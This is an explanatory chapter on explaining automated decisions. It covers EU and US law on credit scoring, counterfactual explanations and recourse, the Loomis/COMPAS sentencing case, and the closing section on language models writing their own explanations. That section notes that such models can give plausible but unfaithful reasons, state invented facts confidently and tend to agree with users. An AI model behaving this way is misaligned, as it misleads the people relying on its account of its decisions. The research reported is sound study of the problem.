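Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. If a company believes that part of an explanation would reveal a business secret or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

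This procedure gives the formula to someone who could test the company's explanation against it, for example by recalculating the score. But it starts only when a company claims the information is protected, and the person may first have to complain or sue. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract. Similar disputes over secret scores arise in criminal courts, where defendants have much more to lose.

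### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer seriously considers a score alongside other evidence, the applicant may not have this right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could still cover that applicant. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies to significant decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. People who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

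The duty falls on whoever uses the system, such as a bank. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already give the person a right to an explanation.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not amend Article 86. The postponed rules start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the full amended timetable.

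The postponed rules include Article 6, the article that determines which systems count as high-risk. In a working paper on the original proposal for the delay, the Council of the EU explained that until Article 6 applies, no system is high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect. The adopted text postpones Article 6 in the same way. A bank's customers therefore cannot use the new right before 2 December 2027.

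Some people may have to wait longer, because the amended Act does not apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before that date unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The wording makes no exception for Article 86. If a bank has used a scoring system unchanged since 2026, someone it refuses a loan in 2028 on the basis of that system may therefore have no right under that article. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

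### The nearest change that would have led to approval

The CJEU's remark about varying a person's data resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and obtain a different one in future, without requiring companies to reveal their models. Their solution was to find the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the desired result:

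minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual record, x′ is an altered record, f is the model's score and y′ is the target score. The first term measures how far the altered record's score is from the target, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to d.

Our loan applicant has an income of 40,000, one missed payment and three years at the address, which gives a score of 6 when 20 is needed. The unchanged record has a distance of zero but misses the target by 14, so its total is 14²λ, or 196λ. Raising the income by 28,000 brings the score to exactly 20, and if every 10,000 of income counts as one unit of distance, the total is 2.8. The unchanged record's total is lower than this when λ = 0.01, at 1.96, but higher when λ = 0.1, at 19.6. Increasing λ thus rules out records that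 miss the target and leaves the nearest one that reaches it.

For a loan, the formula needs a small change. An applicant without the missed payment would score 26, and the squared term would penalise the extra six points as if they were a shortfall. If the bank uses a pass mark, the formula should penalise only scores below it.

The distance also needs a common scale for money, payments and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median and shows how much people typically differ. They then add the scaled changes, which tends to favour altering one or two features over altering many slightly.

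This scale fails for missed payments in our example. If applicants average 0.2 missed payments, at least 80% of them have none, so the median and the median absolute deviation are both zero. The bank can't divide by zero, so it has to choose another scale.

### Who chooses which change to report

Any one of three changes would have led to approval: no missed payment, 28,000 more in income, or seven more years at the address. Which of these is the smallest change depends on how much of each feature counts as one unit of distance.

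| One unit of distance | No missed payment | 28,000 more income | Seven more years | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 payments, 10,000 or 3 years | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | No missed payment |
| 0.5 payments, 20,000 or 3 years | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | More income |
| 0.5 payments, 10,000 or 5 years | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | More years |

The bank could defend any of these scales. It might use 20,000 for income, for example, because incomes vary more across the whole country than among its own applicants. All three explanations are faithful, since each change would have altered the model's output. Testing the model would not reveal that the bank had picked the most convenient explanation.

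The choice affects what the applicant does next. An applicant who is told about the missed payment may blame themselves, but if they are told about the address, they may ask whether the rule is unfair to renters or recent immigrants. A bank that wanted to avoid this question would have a reason to choose a scale that kept the address out of the explanation.

The most useful change to report also depends on the applicant's purpose. Hearing about a real missed payment does little for an applicant who wants to do better next time. But an applicant who never missed a payment needs to hear about it, because it reveals an error in the bank's records. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which would serve both purposes. This is easy for a model with three features, but one with 200 has far more possible changes than anyone would read.

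### What the applicant can actually do

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu instead looked for recourse, meaning changes that the person could really make. For our loan, their method would solve:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) ≥ 20 and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a set of changes to the record x, and A(x) contains only changes this applicant can make. The number of missed payments cannot fall, for example, and years at the address can rise by only one a year.

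Suppose the applicant stays at the same address, misses no more payments and earns 5,000 more each year. After three years, with an income of 55,000 and six years at the address, the score is 27.5 − 20 + 12 = 19.5, just too low for approval. After four years it is 30 − 20 + 14 = 24, and the bank approves the loan. None of the three counterfactuals describes this plan, because each changes one feature and holds the others fixed.

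For models that add up weighted features, the method can also prove that a person has no way to obtain approval. An auditor could run it on everyone a bank has refused and count the people with no options. In experiments on credit scoring, Ustun and colleagues found that ordinary choices in developing a model can significantly affect recourse, an effect that a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice.

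Recourse is a limited standard. A lender could offer every applicant an easy route to approval while using a model that predicts repayment badly. Recourse is also no remedy for someone the bank should have approved, who needs the decision corrected rather than a four-year plan to qualify.

### Objections and replies

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that explanations that single out a few features depend on several doubtful assumptions.

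One assumption is that people can change a feature without affecting others. If our applicant had to move house for a job paying 28,000 more, the years at the address would drop to zero. The score would be 34 − 20 + 0 = 14, and the bank would refuse again. With the move, the applicant would have needed a job paying 40,000 more. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue in *Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (2021) that recourse methods should model how an action affects all the features, instead of changing entries on a form. This would fix the example only if the bank knew how the features influence one another. That depends on how the applicant raises their income, since a pay rise in the current job would not involve a move.

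Features also differ in how easily people can change them. Ustun and colleagues' method excludes impossible changes, but someone has to decide which changes are impossible. A bank may assume that anyone can work longer hours, without knowing that the applicant cares for a sick parent. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in the fact that an explanation is supposed to respect people's freedom to run their own lives, yet to give useful advice the bank must either guess at their circumstances or ask for more private information.

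Statistics about other applicants also fail to solve this problem, because they show how much incomes vary rather than how hard it would be for this person to earn more. A better measure would start from the applicant, who could either tell the bank which features they can change or try out different values in an online tool. A regulator could instead set a standard measure, which would suit some applicants badly but which the bank could not adjust to its own advantage.

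However, letting applicants experiment reveals more of the model. Our three counterfactuals already show that 28,000 of income counts as much as seven years at the address, or 4,000 per year. With enough such answers, a competitor could reconstruct the whole formula. Giving applicants more choice therefore weakens the secrecy that made counterfactuals attractive to companies.

The bank also controls the model that the explanations describe. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models that seemed to require equally difficult changes from different groups to gain approval. When the input was altered slightly, the search for explanations found much easier changes for one group. An auditor who looked only at the ordinary explanations would have thought the models fair. This was a laboratory demonstration, not evidence that lenders do this, but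 it gives auditors a good reason to test the model as well as its explanations.

Finally, banks update their models. Our applicant might wait four years, reach a score of 24, and find that the pass mark has risen to 25. The bank could promise to honour its explanation for a fixed period, but it would then sometimes lend to people who its newer model predicts will default.

### Main reasons in American law

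American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. The requirement to give reasons applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so it avoids the GDPR's difficulty with partly automated decisions.

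In other respects, the American duty is weaker. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Our applicant might therefore learn that the missed payment and the address mattered, but not that seven more years would have been enough.

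Barocas and colleagues treat these reasons and counterfactuals together because both mention some features and leave out others. American lenders also have some choice in how they find the reasons. Under the commentary, they can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. We already know the first average. For the second, suppose the averages are an income of 50,000, 0.4 missed payments and two years at the address, which give a score of 21.

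| Feature | Points compared with all applicants | Points compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −16 | −12 |
| Years at address | −4 | +2 |

The missed payment is the top reason for refusal in both comparisons. The second reason is the address in one comparison but income in the other, where the address counts in the applicant's favour. A lender could lawfully give either set of reasons.

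The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer lending, later said in a press release that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The accompanying *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) barred lenders from using models too complex for them to give accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders must be able to check how accurately a post-hoc explanation reflects the model.

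In another circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not pick reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms when none of them accurately described the real reason. If a model scored an applicant lower because of where they shopped, for instance, the lender could not tick a vague box about insufficient income.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B create that duty and the circulars only interpreted it. But lenders no longer have the agency's official view on complex models, so it is less certain how a court or regulator would treat a lender that relied on an unchecked post-hoc explanation.

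### Do these explanations help people?

Researchers have tested counterfactuals mostly on invented decisions. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict whether a simple system would judge drivers to be over the alcohol limit. People shown counterfactual explanations predicted its decisions more accurately than people shown none, but no more accurately than people shown causal explanations. They still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. So counterfactuals seem to help people understand a simple model, but their advantage over causal explanations seems smaller than people's reactions suggest.

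A game called Alien Zoo comes closer to testing recourse, because players have to change their own choices to get a better result. They feed plants to imaginary creatures, and a hidden model determines whether the herd grows. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer found that players who were periodically shown which choices would have worked better outperformed players who were not. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports a later experiment in which players learned more from seeing the smallest change that would have worked than from seeing a larger one that more closely resembled real examples in the data. This supports Wachter and colleagues' preference for the nearest change, at least in a game. But players can switch plants at once and soon see the result, whereas a loan applicant may need years to raise their income and gets few chances to try again.

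The evidence on loans mainly concerns how people feel. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a loan-approval scenario and varied whether the system offered explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations made people think the information was fairer, and the chance to contest made them think the procedure was fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgment.

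These results are worthwhile, but a bank could improve people's opinion of a refusal without making it easier to overturn. A better test of whether explanations help people contest refusals would give participants a made-up credit history and a refusal, with half of the refusals based on an error in the record. Researchers could then count how many people appealed wrong refusals and how many appealed correct ones. If our applicant had never missed a payment, an explanation that mentioned a missed payment should lead to an appeal, while one that mentioned only income would probably leave the error undiscovered.

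## Risk scores in criminal sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is one of the best-known American rulings on the use of secret scoring methods in criminal cases. The court had to decide whether a judge may use a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people's risk of reoffending, at sentencing when the company that sells the tool won't reveal how it works.

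### The score in Eric Loomis's case

Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, officials prepared a report that included his COMPAS scores.

Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders. It combines a person's criminal record with answers to 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Loomis received high scores for pretrial risk, general risk of reoffending and risk of violent reoffending, shown as three bars on a scale from 1 to 10.

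The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis then asked for a new hearing and made three objections:

- He could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret.
- The score described a group of similar offenders, although he had a right to an individual sentence.
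- COMPAS took his sex into account.

The Supreme Court replied that Loomis could check the accuracy of the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). The court said he could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

The second objection had some support from Wisconsin's own Department of Corrections. It had told staff that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence, even if they had never committed a violent offence. It also expected staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. The court held that a score based on group data could still contribute to an individual sentence, as long as it wasn't the deciding factor.

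The court accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. The court upheld the sentence.

### What the court allowed and what it required

Judges in Wisconsin may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

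These limits are hard to apply, because deciding that someone would be unsafe in the community often amounts to deciding on prison. The judge in Loomis's case had mentioned the score when ruling out probation. At a later hearing, he said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but he could not easily know, since the clinicians misled by biased scores also had plenty of other evidence in front of them.

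Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it. An appeals court would struggle to enforce this distinction, since a judge who relied on the score could give the same reasons as one who only considered it.

The court also required any report containing COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
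- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant checking as populations change.
- Its intended use was in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

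A judge can't tell from any of this how far to discount a particular score. These warnings are the same for every defendant, whereas in the apartment experiments the message that helped people correct the model appeared only for unusual apartments. Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, would have gone further by requiring judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case.

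*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The company, Equivant, presents the ruling in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* as confirmation that the state can keep using COMPAS. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the tool's developer has said he didn't design it for sentencing.

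### What the judge, the defendant and the public could learn

Deeks (2019) points out that sentencing judges have motives for demanding an explanation of a risk score, including the need to give reasons for a sentence and the risk of reversal on appeal. The Wisconsin ruling weakens both motives, because a judge can comply with it by giving reasons that don't involve the score.

The judge could see from the bars that Loomis resembled people who often reoffended. But an expert witness for Loomis testified that the court didn't know how COMPAS had made the comparison, or even whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge also couldn't see what the score left out. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumed the score already accounted for the crime's seriousness might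 give it too little weight.

Loomis could learn his scores and check some of the answers behind them, but he could not find out which answers had mattered or whether correcting one would have lowered his scores. Mistakes are probably common in such a long questionnaire. Rudin notes that if officials mistype 1% of answers, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error, since each has more than 130 answers. With exactly 130 answers and independent errors, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

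Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that Northpointe disclosed some of the factors in the COMPAS formula, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. Published findings on COMPAS's accuracy were mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study for the same department found that the general score met the conventional standard for accuracy but the violence score did not.

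Even the Supreme Court's judges knew little more than this. Abrahamson wrote that they repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe on the tool's history and accuracy.

### Finding unequal errors without the formula

Less than two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS that did not need the formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. They kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial and matched them with public criminal records. They then compared the scores with what these people did over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

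COMPAS's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants.

Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. COMPAS came fairly close to this standard. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

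Both sides could be right because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% and 39% in ProPublica's data. An invented example with simpler numbers shows how this works:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reoffending | 150 of 300 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Reoffending among people rated higher risk | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Reoffending among people rated low risk | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
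| Higher-risk ratings among people who don't reoffend | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |
| Low-risk ratings among people who reoffend | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

Each rating means exactly the same in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a higher-risk rating as such a person in group B. In general, the share of people who don't reoffend but get a higher-risk rating is

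p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

where p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders rated higher risk. For group A, this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.8 = 0.53. For group B, it gives 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.5 = 0.22. If two groups have the same v and t but different values of p, this share must also differ, unless a higher-risk rating is never wrong.

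So no adjustment could have made COMPAS meet both standards in full while its predictions were imperfect and the groups reoffended at different rates. A county has to choose between them, and its choice depends partly on whose interests it considers. A judge reading a score wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares more about the chance of wrongly getting a high score.

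"Reoffending" here means that the police arrested and booked someone. If they arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. A score could then meet Northpointe's standard while reproducing the bias in arrests.

These error rates depend on what people did after COMPAS scored them, so even the complete formula would not have revealed the rates. This is a strong argument for giving auditors access to scores and outcomes, whatever else a company has to explain. The same records are relevant to Loomis's objection about sex. Broward County did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, and among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. This supports the Wisconsin court's view that ignoring sex can make a score misleading.

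ProPublica also fitted its own formula to the scores. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal record and later offending. Rudin objects that ProPublica treated this formula as if it showed how COMPAS works. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can approximate COMPAS scores even if COMPAS never uses race. The objection doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which didn't use the formula.

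### Three rules instead of 137 questions

Rudin's larger argument is that courts don't need a secret model here, because a readable one predicts about as well. An algorithm called CORELS searched the Broward County data for the best short list of rules and produced this one:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
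- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS and had similar rates of both kinds of error. Loomis could also have learned more from it. If his 12 arrests count as prior offences, the third rule applies to him, and he could have seen that correcting a single mistaken entry would not change the prediction. The judge could have seen that the seriousness of the current crime does not affect the list's prediction.

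COMPAS may be simpler than a neural network. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if Northpointe published it. The obstacle is therefore commercial, since nobody would pay much for a model made of three rules. Rudin suggests that governments ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. To keep developers interested, a public body could pay a lump sum for a model and then release it.

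*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) raised further doubts about what courts gain from COMPAS. The study found that online survey respondents with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately and as fairly as COMPAS did. A simple formula with two features also did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the two features were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, and that officials had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders.

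Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US courts, published a rejoinder to the study, which they took as an attack on statistical prediction tools in general. A replication by Lin, Jung and colleagues, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), supports part of their case. On the same data, it found similar results. People were right 64% of the time if they learned the answer after each case and 62% if they didn't, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical model. But on three other datasets, algorithms did better than people. The original result is therefore stronger evidence about COMPAS and one county's data than about statistical prediction as a whole, and it gives no reason to go back to judges' unaided guesses.

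### Objections to using only readable models

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, warn that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. But they also call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold". They want policymakers to acknowledge the loss of accuracy openly and decide whether it is worthwhile. The loss seems small in predicting reoffending. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022), a systematic review, found that simple models such as logistic regression performed about as well as more complex ones.

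A harder objection is that COMPAS sets a low standard. ProPublica compared pairs of defendants and found that the one who reoffended sooner had the higher score about 66% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Northpointe itself has described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. If three rules can match COMPAS, that may be a better argument against using either to imprison people than for replacing COMPAS with the rules. The rule list also gives only a yes or a no, so matching COMPAS at one cut-off doesn't prove that it could rank people as finely as a ten-point scale.

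Companies also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed model should reward only real improvement, as when someone raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. The rule list would be especially hard to game, because people can't change their age and can avoid a longer record only by not getting caught offending. COMPAS's questions about friends and drug use would be easier to game, because defendants could lie.

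Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, but considers this extra effort small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes setting. The apartment experiments showed that people may not examine even a readable model critically. A published rule would still let defence lawyers and researchers look for faults before a hearing, so its value doesn't depend on each judge noticing them.

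### A rule everyone can see may still lack a justification

The first of the three rules predicts that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested. The rule is easy to understand, but many people would want to know why a court should accept it.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and entangled for people to follow, and nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. Describing the rules solves the first problem, but the second requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are.

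According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually judge a visible rule by intuition, asking whether its factors seem relevant and fair. This works for obvious cases, such as a rule that penalises people for their religion, but it works badly for the patterns that make machine learning valuable, which are often ones nobody would have guessed. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined police using hairstyles to predict which group in a park will cause trouble. Even if the prediction were accurate, people would have no story to explain it, and so no easy way to judge it. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

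They conclude that accountability also requires information about how people developed the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The rule list shows why. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A different λ could have produced a longer or shorter list. Someone chose that value, and also chose to predict arrests instead of convictions and to let the algorithm use sex. The finished rules don't include the reasons for these choices.

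The formula also treats every wrong prediction as equally bad, although a false alarm may take away a harmless person's freedom. Courts that weigh these errors differently can treat the same person differently, even if they use the same visible model. For example, another of Rudin's models adds up points for age and earlier arrests and converts the total into a risk of arrest within three years: 50.0% for one point, 73.1% for two and 88.1% for three. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a court should flag anyone whose risk is above 50%, which includes people with two points. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed reoffender, the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, and the court should flag only people with three points or more.

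That ratio is a moral judgment that data can't supply, but the people who set it can write it down and defend it. A public body that buys a risk tool can likewise record and defend its own decisions. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its whole corrections system in 2012 but had not completed a validation study on its own population by 2016, and Loomis might reasonably have asked why. Such records can show that designers acted carefully, but careful designers can still make unfair choices, and a company writing about its own product has an incentive to leave out unflattering details.

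### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Suppose a company kept its risk model secret but offered a post-hoc explanation with every score. The company would want courts to keep buying its scores, while a defendant would want to challenge the score they received. The company would have to choose an explanation method, and different methods can produce different explanations of the same score.

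A hypothetical tool gives everyone 2 points, adds 2 for being unemployed, and adds 5 for anyone who is under 25 or has more than three prior arrests. An unemployed 22-year-old with four prior arrests scores 9. One way to explain this score is to change each feature on its own to match a baseline person, an employed 40-year-old with no arrests who scores 2, and see how far the score falls. Another is to use SHAP with the same baseline.

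| Feature | Changing one feature at a time | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 2 | 2 |
| Under 25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| More than three prior arrests | 0 | 2.5 |

The first method assigns no importance to age or arrests, because either one is enough for the 5 points and removing the other doesn't change the score. Unemployment therefore looks like the only reason for the high score, whereas SHAP ranks it as the least important of the three. Both calculations are correct, but a company worried about seeming to punish poverty would have an obvious reason to prefer SHAP.

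Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that widely used explanation methods often disagree in practice, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Bordt and colleagues (2022) argued that because of this, when the two sides in a dispute have opposing interests, the person explaining the model can pick whichever method and settings suit them, and the person receiving the explanation has little chance of showing that the choice was wrong. Researchers have also shown that explanations can seriously mislead people about how a model works.

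Even if the company chose its explanation method honestly, the defendant could not tell that it had. An independent expert with access to the model could change the defendant's age, arrests and employment in every combination and find the rule that connects them, and the company's explanation would then hardly matter.

The same conflict of interest affects evidence that a score is accurate. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 risk tools, in which Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh found that the validity of most had been tested in only one or two American studies, often by the tool's developers.

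### Access to risk scores in 2025 and 2026

*Algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports that American judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on risk scores over the past decade. It also claims that COMPAS's errors led to lighter sentences for white reoffenders, but ProPublica's data cannot establish this because they covered pretrial scores, not the sentences that followed.

Defendants' access to the models still depends on where they are and on the stage of the case. A 2019 Idaho law, one of the stronger ones, opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and stops companies from using trade secrecy to block such requests in a criminal case. But it covers only pretrial tools, so it would not apply to a sentencing score like the one Loomis challenged.

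Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predictions of a person's risk of committing a crime that are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending using more than these factors count as high-risk, so the main rules for them, like those for credit scoring, will not apply before December 2027.

In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment. The rule would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. It could force companies to reveal more about their models at trial, but the federal rules generally don't apply at sentencing. Wisconsin's rules don't either, so the state's Supreme Court never considered Loomis's argument that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence.

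## Explanations that language models write themselves

The post-hoc explanations in the earlier cases came from a separate method, such as SHAP or Grad-CAM, run on the model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write its own explanation. If a bank gave our loan applicant's form to a language model and asked for a verdict with reasons, the model would write both, in as much detail as the bank requested, but nobody would have measured how it reached the verdict.

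A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it, so it matters whether the verdict or the reasons come first. If the model writes "refuse" and then explains why, the explanation cannot have caused the refusal, although it may still describe the cause correctly. If the model writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, the reasoning can influence the verdict, but the verdict may still depend on something the reasoning leaves out.

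Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that researchers need to test separately whether an explanation is faithful, plausible and useful. Language models are especially likely to give explanations that are plausible but not faithful, because they learn from human writing. That writing includes many sensible reasons for refusing a loan, for example, and a model can give one of them whether or not it affected the decision.

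*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that these models often state invented facts as confidently as real ones, imitate experts' phrasing and citations, and tend to agree with the user. Clinicians could at least see that a heatmap highlighting a patient's bones was odd, but a fluent paragraph about the wrong cause may contain nothing odd.

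### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 puzzles, each a pattern of shapes with one panel missing. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step.

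| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy. The explanation made them more confident (p = 0.01) without making them more accurate.

These figures combine two kinds of explanation. Participants saw text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for some puzzles and heatmaps from a different network for others. They had also just decided whether to accept the AI's answer, and may have been reluctant to reconsider so soon.

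The researchers avoided this second problem in another experiment, in which 100 people saw everything at once. One group of 20 had no help. Four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. People without help got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The other groups got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

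Written explanations did help in a third experiment, which used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that its answers were right 60% of the time. A participant's accuracy therefore depends on two rates:

Accuracy = 0.6 × share of right AI answers accepted + 0.4 × share of wrong AI answers corrected

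| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

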